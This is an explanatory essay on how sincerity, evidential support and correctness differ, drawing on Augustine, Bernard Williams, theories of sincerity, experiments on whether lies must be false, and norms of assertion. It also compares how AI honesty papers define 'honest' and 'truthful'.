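# Honest but Mistaken: How Truthfulness Differs from Accuracy

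## Sincerity, evidence and correctness as three separate questions

An honest speaker says what she believes, whereas an accurate statement fits the facts. People are mostly right about everyday matters, so their honest statements are usually accurate, which makes honesty and accuracy easy to confuse. Philosophers have distinguished the two for centuries, and AI researchers now try to do the same when they test language models.

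A traveller asks a railway clerk which platform the 10.15 leaves from. The clerk checks the current timetable and says "platform 4". A controller moved the train to platform 7 a few minutes earlier, but the news has not reached the ticket office. The clerk's answer is sincere and based on good evidence, but it is incorrect.

Her answer was an assertion because she presented a proposition, that the train leaves from platform 4, as true. If she had said "4, at a guess", or spoken the line in a play, she would not have asserted it. Her belief is what she takes to be true, whether or not she tells anyone. Her evidence is the information she has that bears on the question, such as the timetable, her experience of how often it is right, and any announcement she has heard. This example doesn't require a theory of truth. Her answer is true if the train leaves from platform 4 and false if it does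 not.

The clerk's answer is *sincere* if it matches what she believes, *supported* if her evidence makes it reasonable to believe, and *correct* if it is true. To check all three, someone would have to find out what she believes, examine the evidence she had, and look at the platform.

Unlike truth, support depends on what evidence a person has at the time. The clerk has evidence for platform 4, while the controller has evidence for platform 7. If a colleague had shown the clerk a note about the change, the clerk's evidence would no longer have supported "platform 4", even though the train's actual platform would have been the same. Before the controller made the change, the same statement based on the same evidence would have been correct.

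### The eight cases

Each question has a yes-or-no answer that doesn't settle either of the others, so there are eight possible combinations. The clerk example can illustrate all of them.

| Sincere | Supported | Correct | Case | At the ticket window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Ordinary good answer | She reads 4 in the current timetable and says 4. The train leaves from 4. |
| yes | yes | no | Well-founded honest mistake | She reads 4 in the current timetable and says 4. The controller has just moved the train to 7. |
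| yes | no | yes | Lucky guess | She does not look, feels sure it is 4, and says 4. It is 4. |
| yes | no | no | Careless error | She takes 4 from last year's timetable and says 4. The train leaves from 7. |
| no | no | no | Ordinary lie | She reads 4, believes it, and says 7 out of spite. The train leaves from 4. |
| no | no | yes | Lie that turns out true | She reads 4, believes it, and says 7 out of spite. The controller has just moved the train to 7. |
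| no | yes | yes | True lie with the evidence behind it | The timetable shows 4, but a dream has convinced her that it is 7. She says 4 to mislead. It is 4. |
| no | yes | no | False lie with the evidence behind it | The same dream and the same lie, but the controller has just moved the train to 9. |

The two dream cases are less contrived than they look. Each needs a speaker who believes something against her own evidence and then, meaning to deceive, says what the evidence favours, and such people are not so rare. Colin McGinn, reviewing a book on truthfulness for *The New York Review of Books* in 2003, imagined a cigarette executive who sincerely believes that his product is harmless because he has wishfully ignored the best evidence. When he tells customers so, he makes a careless error. If he told a regulator that cigarettes are dangerous in order to placate her, he would be saying something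 true and well supported that he does not believe.

Belief and evidence both come in degrees, but the grid treats each as a yes or no. The "no" under "sincere" also covers a clerk who has no idea of the platform and confidently announces 4, although she is not hiding a contrary belief. Still, the grid shows how little a traveller learns from an empty platform. The traveller knows only that the answer was incorrect, which is true in four of the eight cases, and in two of those four the clerk did not lie.

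### Augustine on the faults of a speaker who does not lie

Augustine, in *De mendacio* ("On Lying"), separated sincerity from correctness in terms that philosophers still quote. Augustine (354–430), the bishop of Hippo, wanted to settle what a lie is before accusing anyone of telling one. Whoever utters what he holds in his mind as belief or opinion, he wrote, "even though it be false, he lies not". The liar has a double heart: he holds one thought to be true and keeps it back, and he brings out another in its place. Augustine drew the consequence that a man may say a false thing without lying and a true thing while lying. The test is "the sense of his own mind" and not the state of the world. (Later writers disagree about whether a true statement can be a lie.)

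Augustine did not excuse every sincere speaker. In *De Mendacio*, he writes that such a speaker is not "without fault" if he believes what he ought not to believe, or thinks he knows what he does not know, "even though it should be true". The lucky guess and the careless error therefore share a fault. It lies in how the speaker's belief relates to his evidence, not in falsity, since the lucky guess is true. A chapter later, Augustine calls this fault "the error of temerity", or rashness, and says that people who pass on such beliefs in good faith are guilty of it but not of lying.

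In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, a review of experiments on the rules of assertion, Kneer and Marsili read Augustine's passage as describing three kinds of fault: mistaken, unreasonable and accidentally false beliefs. Their reading seems to put more weight on falsity than Augustine did, since he warns that being right does not excuse the speaker.

But the passage can also be read as a criticism of the clerk with the current timetable, even though nobody could say that she ought not to have believed it. She probably thought she knew the platform, but she did not, because nobody can know what is false. Augustine contrasted believing, in which a person can be firm while aware that he does not know, with opining, in which he thinks he knows. His words about taking the unknown for the known apply to the clerk if read strictly, but not if read as a warning against overconfidence.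 Philosophers now have a version of the same dispute, over whether the rules of assertion permit a speaker to assert only what she knows, or also what she has good reason to believe.

### Williams on Sincerity and Accuracy

The best-known modern account is in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) by the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams, the book that McGinn was reviewing. Williams held that truthfulness rests on two basic virtues, Sincerity and Accuracy. Sincerity means that what you say reveals what you believe, and Accuracy means that "you do the best you can to acquire true beliefs".

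Williams's term "Accuracy" is easy to misunderstand. He uses it for a quality of people who take the trouble to get things right, whereas the word ordinarily describes statements, maps and watches that are right. A person can therefore have a great deal of Accuracy in Williams's sense and still be wrong.

Williams called this a virtue, and not just reliability, because human inquirers work against resistance. An artificial satellite gathers and transmits information reliably, but nobody praises its character. Some of the resistance comes from the world, where finding things out takes time and effort, so people have to decide how much of an "investigative investment" a question deserves. The rest comes from the inquirer's own laziness, wishful thinking and self-deception. The two kinds of obstacle tend to reinforce each other. An inquirer seldom knows exactly which avenues she has left unexplored,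 so she can easily persuade herself that she has done enough when she just wants to stop. If the clerk telephoned the control room before every answer, customers would wait too long. Checking the current timetable is worth the effort, but she has to keep doing it even late on a Friday, when an old copy is closer to hand.

On Williams's account, Accuracy covers the inquirer's methods as well as her will, and the methods must be of a kind that leads to true beliefs. His example of a bad method is Roman augury. Before a battle the Romans offered grain to chickens, and took it as a good sign if the birds ate. When the chickens refused, one admiral threw them into the sea and went on to lose the battle. The omen was correct, but augury was still a poor way of predicting battles. Even perfect diligence in watching the birds would not have given a priest Accuracy. Accuracy requires more than effort,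 but it does not require being right every time.

A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives an example of how Accuracy can fail to reach the truth. Somebody in a primitive society shouts that a bear is coming, but it is an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is false, but the speaker was truthful by Williams's standards because the warning was sincere and as careful as the circumstances allowed. The reviewer meant this as an objection to Williams's larger project of defending the idea of truth by way of these virtues, since they may yield better and better justifications without ever delivering the truth itself. Whether or not that objection succeeds, Williams could accept that the speaker was truthful but wrong, since he said himself that inquiry into difficult questions seldom yields certainty.

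McGinn went further and argued that truth is no part of the virtues, because people can only weigh the evidence and assert what it justifies. If someone finds a man holding a smoking gun over a corpse and concludes that he fired it, nobody can reasonably criticise that person, even if the man is innocent. A gambler who is certain through wishful thinking that he will win the lottery, and then wins it, deserves no credit for having been right. In McGinn's view, a duty to respect the evidence covers everything that Accuracy was supposed to cover, and a further duty to believe the truth would add nothing.

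Williams had an answer to this line of thought, though he aimed it at the pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty. He argued that some ways of arriving at beliefs, such as brainwashing or voting for a hypothesis drawn blindfold from a hat, do not count as justification because they give no reason to think the belief *true*. McGinn conceded that this may well be right but denied that it makes truth part of the duty. Both seem to have a point, and the points are compatible. The clerk does her part by consulting the timetable, whether or not the train has moved. But she should consult a timetable rather than a horoscope because timetables are a fairly good guide to where trains are. So truth explains what counts as evidence, but it does not follow that she has failed as an inquirer whenever her belief is false.

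Williams noted that one can define Sincerity by mentioning only what the speaker believes, and that truth comes in indirectly, because beliefs aim at truth. Any definition of Accuracy, however, must mention truth.

### Two meanings of "truthful"

Writers in ethics and AI research use the word "truthful" in two senses, and some of the eight cases count as truthful in one sense but not in the other.

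In ethics, "truthful" describes a person. Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, a dissertation on Williams, distinguishes truthfulness, a property of persons, from truth, a property of judgments. Pocius observes that people often use "truthful" as a synonym for "honest" but thinks they should not, because the word also suggests that a person cares about the truth.

In several AI papers the word describes a record of statements. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, gave three definitions, where S is any statement:

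- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, it believes S.
- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering the internal states of language models, follows the same usage. It states that anything a truthful model asserts must be factually correct, whether or not the model believes it. By that standard, the clerk who says 7 out of spite, just after the train has moved to 7, has made a truthful statement and the clerk who reads the current timetable and says 4 has not, though an ethicist would judge both cases the other way.

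The conflict is a little milder in practice. Hardly anyone can make many statements without being wrong sometimes, so Evans and colleagues also count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods and especially avoids "negligent" ones. Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the evidence, which the three earlier definitions left out.

"Accuracy" causes similar trouble. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. Accuracy in this sense is correctness of belief, unlike Williams's Accuracy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "incompetence" for stating a falsehood that the system assesses as true. The word is harsh for a clerk who gives a wrong time from an up-to-date timetable, and it applies equally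 to a colleague who reads from last year's.

The vocabulary from here on is as follows.

| What is at issue | Term used here | Usual term in ethics | Usual term in the AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement matches the speaker's belief | sincere | sincere | honest |
| The speaker's evidence makes the statement reasonable to believe | supported | justified | – |
| The statement is true | correct | true | truthful |
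| The belief is true | correct | true | undeluded, or accurate |
| The speaker takes trouble to get things right | care for accuracy | Accuracy (Williams's capital letter) | – |
| The speaker says what she believes and takes care that her beliefs are supported | truthful | truthful | – |

Lowercase "accuracy" means how well a belief or statement fits the facts. An "honest mistake" is any sincere assertion that is false. The term applies whether or not the speaker was careful, so an honest mistake may or may not be someone's fault.

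## What makes an assertion sincere, and whether a lie must be false

The clerk at the ticket window knew what she believed and only had to choose whether to say it. On the simplest account, an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes it. The American philosopher John Searle generalized this account in 1969, arguing that each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind. An assertion expresses a belief, and thanks express gratitude. The act is sincere if the speaker is really in that state. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, calls this account "Sincerity as Showing" and describes it as the orthodox view among philosophers.

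The account works only if people can express beliefs they don't have. In one ordinary sense they can't, just as nobody can express anger without being angry, so Eriksson prefers a weaker sense, which he takes from the philosopher Wayne Davis. In this sense, you express a belief when you give hearers a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think you hold it. When the spiteful clerk says "platform 7", she gives the traveller a reason to think she believes it, but she doesn't, so her assertion is insincere.

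### Speakers who do not know their own minds

The simple account has a problem when a speaker is wrong about what she thinks or feels. Eriksson imagines a man called Michael who mistakenly believes that he likes cherries. When someone asks about his preferences, he says "Cherries, yummy". His words express a liking that he does not have, so on the simple account he is not sincere, although he is hiding nothing. If he had instead said "I like cherries", he would have expressed the belief that he likes them, which he does hold, and he would count as sincere but mistaken. It seems odd that his sincerity should depend on which of these phrases he used.

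Self-deception raises the same difficulty. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves her bank's letters unopened, changes the subject when her accountant calls, and tells her brother that the shop is doing well. Philosophers disagree about what people like her believe, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* lists whether self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs among the open questions. If she has talked herself into believing the shop is doing well, she is sincere, and her fault is the same as that of McGinn's wishful cigarette executive. If she still believes the shop is failing, and only thinks she believes otherwise, she is not sincere on the simple account. If she believes both things, she is sincere, but she also asserts something she believes is false, which is what most philosophers mean by lying. Her brother could reasonably want to know whether she was being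 honest with him without first settling the theory of self-deception.

Some people act against what they say they believe. A manager says that women make just as good engineers as men. He argues for it well and would be offended if anyone doubted him. But he marks down applications with women's names on them, and is surprised each time a woman on his team solves a hard problem. He believes what he says if a belief is what a person will defend when the question comes up, but not if it is what a person acts on. Eric Schwitzgebel, an American philosopher who has written about such people, thinks that both answers are too simple. On his view, to believe something is to have a whole range of dispositions, and the manager has only some of them. If Schwitzgebel is right, and being sincere just means saying what one believes, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the manager is sincere.

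### Rival accounts of sincerity

Cases like these have led philosophers to look for another state of mind that sincerity requires. One proposal is that a sincere speaker must think she believes what she says, whether or not she does. Another is that she must consciously judge it to be true. Andreas Stokke takes the second approach in *Lying and Insincerity* (2018). He treats insincerity as a "shallow" phenomenon, which depends on a speaker's conscious attitudes and not on her deeper motivations. On both proposals, the self-deceived shopkeeper and the manager are sincere.

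But each proposal has awkward cases. A two-year-old who says that the cat is outside is surely sincere, but she probably doesn't yet know what a belief is, so she can't take herself to have one. A man in therapy accepts his therapist's word that deep down he believes his brother cheated him, but whenever he considers the idea, it seems false to him. If he then tells a cousin "my brother cheated me", he takes himself to believe it, and may really believe it, but he is presenting as true something that seems false to him. And a clerk can sincerely say "platform 4" from long habit while thinking only about her lunch.

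| Speaker | Believes it | Takes herself to believe it | Consciously judges it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper, if underneath she believes that the shop is failing | no | yes | yes |
| The two-year-old | yes | no | yes |
| The man in therapy, if the therapist is right | yes | yes | no |
| The clerk thinking about lunch | yes | yes | no |

If the shopkeeper, the child and the clerk are sincere, and the man in therapy is not, then no column is correct for all four. Chan and Kahane (2011) reach a similar result in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*. They argue that there are counterexamples to the simple account and to each of four replacements, including one on which an assertion is insincere only if it expresses none of the candidate states.

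Someone who favours the self-knowledge account can reply by restating it as an account of *in*sincerity, on which a speaker is insincere if she takes herself not to believe what she says. On this version, the child is not insincere. Neither is the man in therapy, but the defender might accept that, since the man is not hiding anything from his cousin. Someone who favours conscious judgment can ask what the clerk would judge if she stopped to think. But stopping to think can change a person's mind, so her answer might not be what she thought when she spoke. The difference is negligible for beliefs about railway platforms but might not be for the manager's views about women.

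Defenders of the simple account can also reply that the counterexamples concern a different question. Eriksson suggests that "sincerity" is ambiguous between several conceptions, and that the hard cases bring out other conceptions rather than refute the orthodox one. On one of these, spontaneity, a sincere speaker says what is in her mind without calculating. But spontaneity can't be enough on its own, because, as the philosopher Richard Moran has pointed out, spontaneous speech can come from self-deception, confusion or shallowness. The shopkeeper's "doing well" may be as spontaneous as anything she says.

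Eriksson's diagnosis seems right, because hearers want different things from a sincere speaker. The shopkeeper's brother may want to know whether she is trying to fool him, and then her conscious judgment matters most. A woman applying to the manager wants to know how he will treat her, which his conscious judgment doesn't reliably predict. In most conversations, people believe what they consciously judge to be true and know that they do, so the accounts agree and the simple one is enough.

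### The speaker who does not care

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a kind of speaker for whom belief hardly matters. In *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a bestselling book in 2005, he imagined a Fourth of July orator who talks about how God guided the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot. He is not trying to deceive anyone about American history, and he does not care whether his remarks are true. Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. A bullshitter ignores the truth and conceals his indifference to it, though what he says may well be correct.

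If the orator has no opinion about divine guidance, his remarks are insincere on the simple account, because he does not believe them. It is less clear whether he is lying. Viebahn surveys the debate in *What does it take to tell a lie?* and notes that philosophers agree that a liar disbelieves what she asserts, but not on what disbelief is. If disbelieving a statement means taking it to be false, the orator is not a liar. If it only means not taking the statement to be true, he may be one, and so may the clerk who has no idea which platform is right but confidently announces platform 4.

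An orator who happens to believe it all is a harder case. Suppose he grew up on these stories and never doubted them, but would have told a different crowd the opposite. His statement matches his belief, so he passes the simple test, even though his belief had nothing to do with why he spoke. An obvious fix is to require that a sincere speaker say something *because* she believes it. Eriksson goes further with a conception he calls "Sincerity as a Communicative Virtue", which includes the speaker's intention in communicating her attitudes and her justification for what she says.

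Building justification into sincerity has a cost. The clerk who honestly relies on last year's timetable would no longer be fully sincere, and the word would no longer mark the difference between her and a liar. It is clearer to say that the believing orator's statement is sincere, and that what he lacks is care for accuracy. (Some writers call chatbots bullshitters too, which raises the further question of whether a chatbot believes anything.)

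### Sincere mistakes about one's own mind

It is hard to see how a person could sincerely say "I have a headache" and be wrong. Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes have often held that nobody can be wrong about the present contents of her own mind. If they were right, honest mistakes about those contents would be impossible, and a hearer who knew that the speaker was sincere would also know that she was correct.

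In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson challenged the assumption that people know the causes of their own judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually all of them denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explaining their own judgments often do not observe the cause and instead fall back on common ideas about what would be a good reason for such a choice, much as an onlooker would.

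There is no reason to think that the shoppers were lying when they said that position had played no part. They were honestly mistaken about *why* they preferred a pair, but they may have been right about which pair they preferred. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people have good access to much of what is in their minds, such as their current sensations and plans. So someone could accept all of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence and still hold that reports of present feelings cannot be wrong.

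Schwitzgebel attacked that position in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). He argued that people make gross mistakes about their current conscious experience, even when they attend to it carefully and in good conditions. In one of his examples, his wife remarks that he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He considers the matter honestly, finds no anger and says so. By his own account he is wrong, because she can read his face better than he can read his mind. Many people also think that they see a wide area in front of them clearly, all at once. If they look straight ahead and bring a playing card in slowly from the side, they are surprised by how near the centre it has to come before they can identify it.

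A defender of infallibility could reply that the person described her experience correctly, and that the card example refutes only her theory that her eyes could pick out detail at the edges. This reply has some force for the card example but is less convincing for the dishes example, since "I'm not angry" is a plain report and not a theory. Schwitzgebel also points to disagreements that reflection doesn't resolve. Some people insist that thinking has a conscious feel of its own, beyond any images or inner speech, while others look for such a feel and deny that it exists. Either their minds differ enormously or some of them are mistaken. Headaches and other vivid sensations remain the best cases for infallibility, but reports of them are a small part of what people say about themselves.

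Neither work is mainly about reports of belief. The British philosopher Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the world rather than search your mind for a belief, and answer "yes" if war looks likely. This probably explains why people are usually right about what they believe, since the same thinking produces both the opinion and the report. But it also shows how they can be wrong. Asked "do you believe that women make equally good engineers?", the manager considers women and engineering and concludes that they do, which doesn't reveal how he reads job applications. His answer "I believe that they do" can then be sincere, because he thinks he believes it, but incorrect, because judged by his conduct he does not.

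### Two definitions of lying

In the reverse of an honest mistake, the speaker disbelieves a statement that turns out to be true. For example, the clerk says 7 out of spite, not knowing that the controller has just moved the train to 7. Philosophers disagree about whether she has lied, and Viebahn sets out the two positions as follows.

- Subjectivism: A lies to B only if A asserts something to B that A disbelieves.
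- Objectivism: A lies to B only if A asserts something to B that A disbelieves *and that is false*.

Subjectivists therefore think that the clerk lied, and objectivists think that she tried to lie and failed. Augustine and Williams were subjectivists, as are most philosophers who write on lying today, including Stokke. The review of Stokke's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts his definition with the one usually traced to Augustine, which includes an intention to deceive.

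The definitions use "only if" because lying may have further conditions. Most of these philosophers distinguish lying from misleading. In Viebahn's example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before but knows that he was killed shortly afterwards. "He's fine" would be a lie. "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would not be, because the doctor believes it, though she means the woman to draw a false conclusion. A sincere and correct assertion can therefore be deceptive. A lie may also be told without any intention to deceive. A witness threatened by a murderer tells the investigator that he saw nothing, although they both know there is video of him watching the crime. Many philosophers now count this as a lie and have dropped the intention to deceive from their definitions. These disputes are independent of the one about whether a lie must be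 false.

Thomas Carson, an objectivist, tells a story about fishing. Two friends each catch a fish, but their lines have crossed, so the man who caught the big fish thinks he caught the small one. Meaning to deceive his father, he tells him that he caught a very large fish. Carson's intuition is that the man did not lie, because he did catch a large fish. Stokke has the opposite intuition and offers his own case. In an age when people think that wet dirt generates rats, Robert asks Thomas where rats come from, because he has an exam. Thomas shares the common opinion and wants Robert to fail, so he says that other rats give birth to them. Robert writes this down and fails. Stokke thinks Thomas has plainly lied. The example also suggests that true lies may be less unusual than they seem, because anyone who denies a widespread false belief in order to deceive will say something true.

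Angelo and John Turri, who have done most to defend objectivism by experiment, also give arguments from ordinary reasoning. If you hear that a man lied about where Smith was and that his audience believed him, you conclude that the audience was wrong about Smith. And a person accused of lying seems to clear herself by showing that what she said was true. Subjectivists can explain both without requiring lies to be false. People are mostly right about everyday matters, so what they disbelieve is mostly false, and it is reasonable to infer that a lie is false even if it need not be. The defence "but it was true" works because the accuser has usually inferred that the person was lying from the fact that what she said was false. That defence would not help the spiteful clerk much if the traveller had seen her read 4 in the timetable before she said 7.

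Objectivists explain the opposite intuitions by saying that people confuse lying with trying to lie, which feel the same to the speaker. But both sides accept that some attempts at lying fail. Suppose a woman on a rainy holiday types "the weather is great" to deceive a friend, and the app crashes without sending it. She may think she has lied, but she has not, and few people would say that she had. If people can tell an attempt from a lie in her case, it is not obvious why they should fail to do so with Thomas.

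### Experiments on true lies

Since philosophers' intuitions conflict, several researchers have asked ordinary speakers. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay published the first such study in 1981 (their description is quoted in hellog, 2016, a blog on the history of English). They supposed that a typical lie has three elements: it is false, the speaker believes that it is false, and she intends to deceive. They then wrote eight stories, one for each combination of these elements. In the story that tests whether a lie must be false, Katerina wants to avoid an arithmetic test and tells her mother that she is sick. Katerina is surprised when her mother finds that she really is sick, and she later develops measles. Of 68 participants, 50 said that she had lied, 14 said that she had not, and four could not say. Across the stories, the speaker's belief mattered most to whether people called something a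 lie, followed by the intention to deceive and then actual falsity. Later studies with Arabic and Spanish speakers gave similar results.

Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying* (2015), objected that these stories differed in more than the elements under test, and that the participants knew the purpose of the study. They wrote more closely matched stories about a man called Jacob, whose friend Mary has exposed government corruption. Federal agents ask him where she is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. In one version, he tries to protect her by saying she is at the grocery store, where the agents find her. In the other, he honestly says she is at her brother's house. The experimenters asked some of the 170 participants whether Jacob had lied, and others whether he had told the truth, counting "no" to the second question as an accusation of lying.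 In the dishonest but true version, 78.3% accused him of lying, compared with 8% in the honest but false version.

The Turris suspected that the question had skewed this result, which seemed to clearly support subjectivism. Participants might have answered from Jacob's point of view, since he certainly thought he was lying, or they might have said "yes" to show their disapproval of him. So in a second experiment, the Turris gave 167 new people four possible answers, which separated what Jacob tried to do from what he did. Mary is at the grocery store in every version of the story.

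| Jacob thinks she is at | Jacob says she is at | Most common answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the grocery store | the grocery store | tried to tell the truth and succeeded | 95% |
| her brother's house | her brother's house | tried to tell the truth but failed | 88% |
| her brother's house | the grocery store | tried to tell a lie but failed | 88% |
| the grocery store | her brother's house | tried to tell a lie and succeeded | 95% |

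In a third experiment, the Turris asked 80 people whether Jacob had tried to lie and actually lied, or had tried to lie and only thought he had. When his dishonest statement was false, 90% said he actually lied, compared with 10% when it was true. The Turris concluded that a lie must be false.

Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann replied in 2016 that the new answers had changed what participants were being asked. For a subjectivist, someone who tries to lie and gets the words out has lied, so "tried to lie but failed" makes little sense as a description of Jacob. Participants looking for something Jacob had failed to do might have settled on his failure to say anything false. To test this, the researchers added a few words to each of the Turris' answers, so that people chose between saying that Jacob lied "although what he said turned out to be true" and that he did not "because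 what he said turned out to be true". With the truth of his statement already in both answers, 72% said he lied in the revised second experiment, and 81% in the revised third. The researchers also tried the original format on a story in which Jacob makes a promise and then fails to keep it. Most participants chose the answer that he "tried to make a promise but failed to make a promise", although he obviously did make one. That is strong evidence that people were not reading such answers literally.

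Turri and Turri responded in *Lying, Fast and Slow* (published online in 2019) with five more experiments, most of which did not depend on the disputed wording. People who had to decide quickly whether someone had lied said she had in 90% of cases where her statement was false and 59% where it was true, and they took about a fifth of a second longer when it was true. Another group had to reflect for at least half a minute and expected to justify their answers, but the gap remained, at 94% to 58%. The Turris also asked 103 people to describe a deceptive statement in one word. When the statement was false, 58% wrote "lie" or something like it, compared with 20% when it was true.

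In another experiment, participants read about Samantha, who tells her boss that a colleague is in the board room. If the story called this "lying", they tended to conclude that the colleague was somewhere else. This is weak evidence about the definition, since a subjectivist would conclude the same thing because Samantha probably knows where her colleague is. The drop from about 90% to under 60% is a bigger problem for subjectivists, because the truth of her statement should have made no difference if people cared only about the speaker's belief.

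The remaining experiment returned to the disputed format. Karen thinks that her children swam in a neighbour's pool and tells the neighbour that they did not, which happens to be true. Given the choice between "lied" and "didn't lie", 67% of participants said that she lied. Only 26% said so when the options were "thinks she lied and did actually lie" and "thinks she lied but did not actually lie". The Turris took the difference to show that many people given the simpler options had answered from Karen's point of view.

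Wiegmann tested that explanation in 2023, again using Karen. He told half of 300 participants to answer from their own perspective and to use all the facts in the story. Of these, 73.3% said that Karen had lied, compared with 72.7% of the others. In a second experiment, he gave people the Turris' two answers and then asked what they had meant. Of those who had chosen "thinks she lied but did not actually lie", 58% classified their own answer as "Karen did lie". They probably hadn't just changed their minds when asked again, since people who had answered a simple yes-or-no question hardly ever changed their answers. Finally, he asked 150 people whether Karen lied although her statement was factually true, or did not lie because it was true, and 82% said that she lied.

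Wiegmann's results make it hard to maintain that a lie, in the ordinary sense of the word, must be false. But the Turris had already retreated from that claim by 2019, when they thought the best interpretation might be that lies are *typically* false, just as birds typically fly although penguins don't. Wiegmann accepts that his findings are compatible with this view, which fits both sets of results. Most adults will call a statement a lie if the speaker disbelieved it, even if it was true, but they do so more readily and more quickly if it was false. A minority, about a fifth to two fifths in the simpler formats, won't call the true statement a lie. They may have a different concept of lying, or they may have the same concept and be less willing to apply it to atypical cases.

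### Why an honest mistake is not a lie

The clerk who reads 4 in the timetable and says 4 is not lying under either the subjectivist or the objectivist definition, because both require a liar to disbelieve what she says. Objectivists only add that the statement must be false. The participants agreed that honest mistakes are not lies, and only 8% accused Jacob of lying when he honestly gave the wrong address. When the Turris asked whether he had "told the truth about Mary's location", most of those asked said that he had, although she was somewhere else. They seem to have used "told the truth" to mean that he was sincere. When the Turris let participants separate the attempt from the result, they said that he had tried to tell the truth and failed.

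So an empty platform alone can't show that the clerk lied. The Turris draw a related conclusion about lie detectors, which they suggest are better described as dishonesty detectors. A machine that measures a person's pulse or scans her brain might one day reveal that she disbelieves what she is saying, but it can't reveal whether her friend is at the grocery store.

Young children are the exception to this agreement. In a 1990 study by Strichartz and Burton, preschoolers and first-graders judged whether a puppet had lied only by whether its statement was true. Fifth-graders had begun to consider what the speaker believed, and adults gave belief more weight than the facts. A five-year-old would probably call the clerk a liar because the train left from platform 7.

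## Whether an honest false assertion breaks a rule

The clerk who read 4 in the timetable did not lie when she sent the traveller to an empty platform, but she may have broken some other rule. In 1996 the British philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested that assertion has a single rule of its own, much as chess has its own rules. The rule has the form "assert p only if p has C", where p is what the speaker asserts and C is a property philosophers have to identify. In *Truth and assertion*, Marsili sorts their proposals for C into four groups.

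A rule of this kind applies to assertions only as assertions, so a statement can satisfy it and still be a bad thing to say. Whiting, in *Stick to the Facts*, imagines a killer with an axe who asks a father where his sons are. The father should not truthfully answer that they are in the bedroom, but that is because of what the killer would do next, not because of any standard for assertion. A speaker can likewise follow the rule while being rude or giving away a secret. Someone who breaks the rule has still made an assertion, just as a speeding driver is still driving.

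### Four candidate rules

| Rule | Wording | Some defenders | The clerk's "platform 4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge rule | Assert p only if you know that p. | Timothy Williamson, Keith DeRose, John Hawthorne | breaks it |
| Truth rule | Assert p only if p is true. | Matthew Weiner, Daniel Whiting | breaks it |
| Reasonable-belief rule | Assert p only if it is reasonable for you to believe p. | Igor Douven, Jennifer Lackey | keeps it |
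| Belief rule | Assert p only if you believe p. | Kent Bach, Frank Hindriks | keeps it |

Three of these rules match the three questions about the clerk. The belief rule requires her assertion to be sincere, the reasonable-belief rule requires it to be supported, and the truth rule requires it to be correct. The knowledge rule requires all three, because a person who knows something believes it, has good grounds for it and is right. Philosophers call the knowledge and truth rules *factive* because they permit only true assertions, so every honest mistake breaks them.

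The views within each group vary. Jonathan Kvanvig's version of the reasonable-belief rule also requires the speaker to hold the belief. Other philosophers let the amount of evidence required vary with the occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, a host is fairly sure that the curry he has defrosted contains no cheese. He may say so to a guest who mildly dislikes cheese, but perhaps not to one with a deadly allergy. Bach's view is stricter than it looks, because he thinks that people should believe only what they know. On his view, the clerk kept the rule for asserting but broke a rule for believing. Gerken and Petersen note in *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* that other accounts of what people ought to believe would give other results.

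The truth rule looks too lenient, since it permits a lucky guess and even the spiteful clerk's lie about platform 7, which turned out to be true. Its defenders can reply that the rule also requires evidence. Williamson, who rejects the truth rule, supplied the principle they need, which is that if you should do something only under a certain condition, you should do it only if you have evidence that the condition holds. For example, we should bury only the dead, so we should bury someone only if we have evidence that he is dead. In the same way, someone who should assert only truths should not assert things at random.

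### How do you know?

Suppose the traveller asks the clerk, "How do you know?" The question is appropriate even though the clerk has not said that she knows anything, and it presupposes that she does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the American philosopher Peter Unger pointed out in 1975 that hearers can respond to almost any assertion this way, and that a speaker can't dismiss the question by replying that she never claimed to know. Williamson added that "Do you know that?" is a sharper challenge and "You don't know that!" is sharper still.

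The argument for the knowledge rule is that it explains these facts. If speakers may assert only what they know, hearers are entitled to assume that a speaker knows, and a hearer with doubts will naturally ask about that knowledge. Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, adds evidence from how people ask for information and decline to give it. "Which platform?" and "Do you know which platform?" are practically the same request. A clerk who cannot help will answer "I don't know" to either, even though the first question is about a train rather than her knowledge.

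The rival explanation is that a traveller who asks "How do you know?" wants the clerk's reasons. The clerk can answer, "It's in the timetable". Graham (2023) observes in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion* that nobody then concedes that her reasons are excellent and asks again how she knows. Hearers also ask "Are you sure?" and "How can you be certain?" If "How do you know?" showed that people may assert only what they know, these questions would show that people may assert only what is certain.

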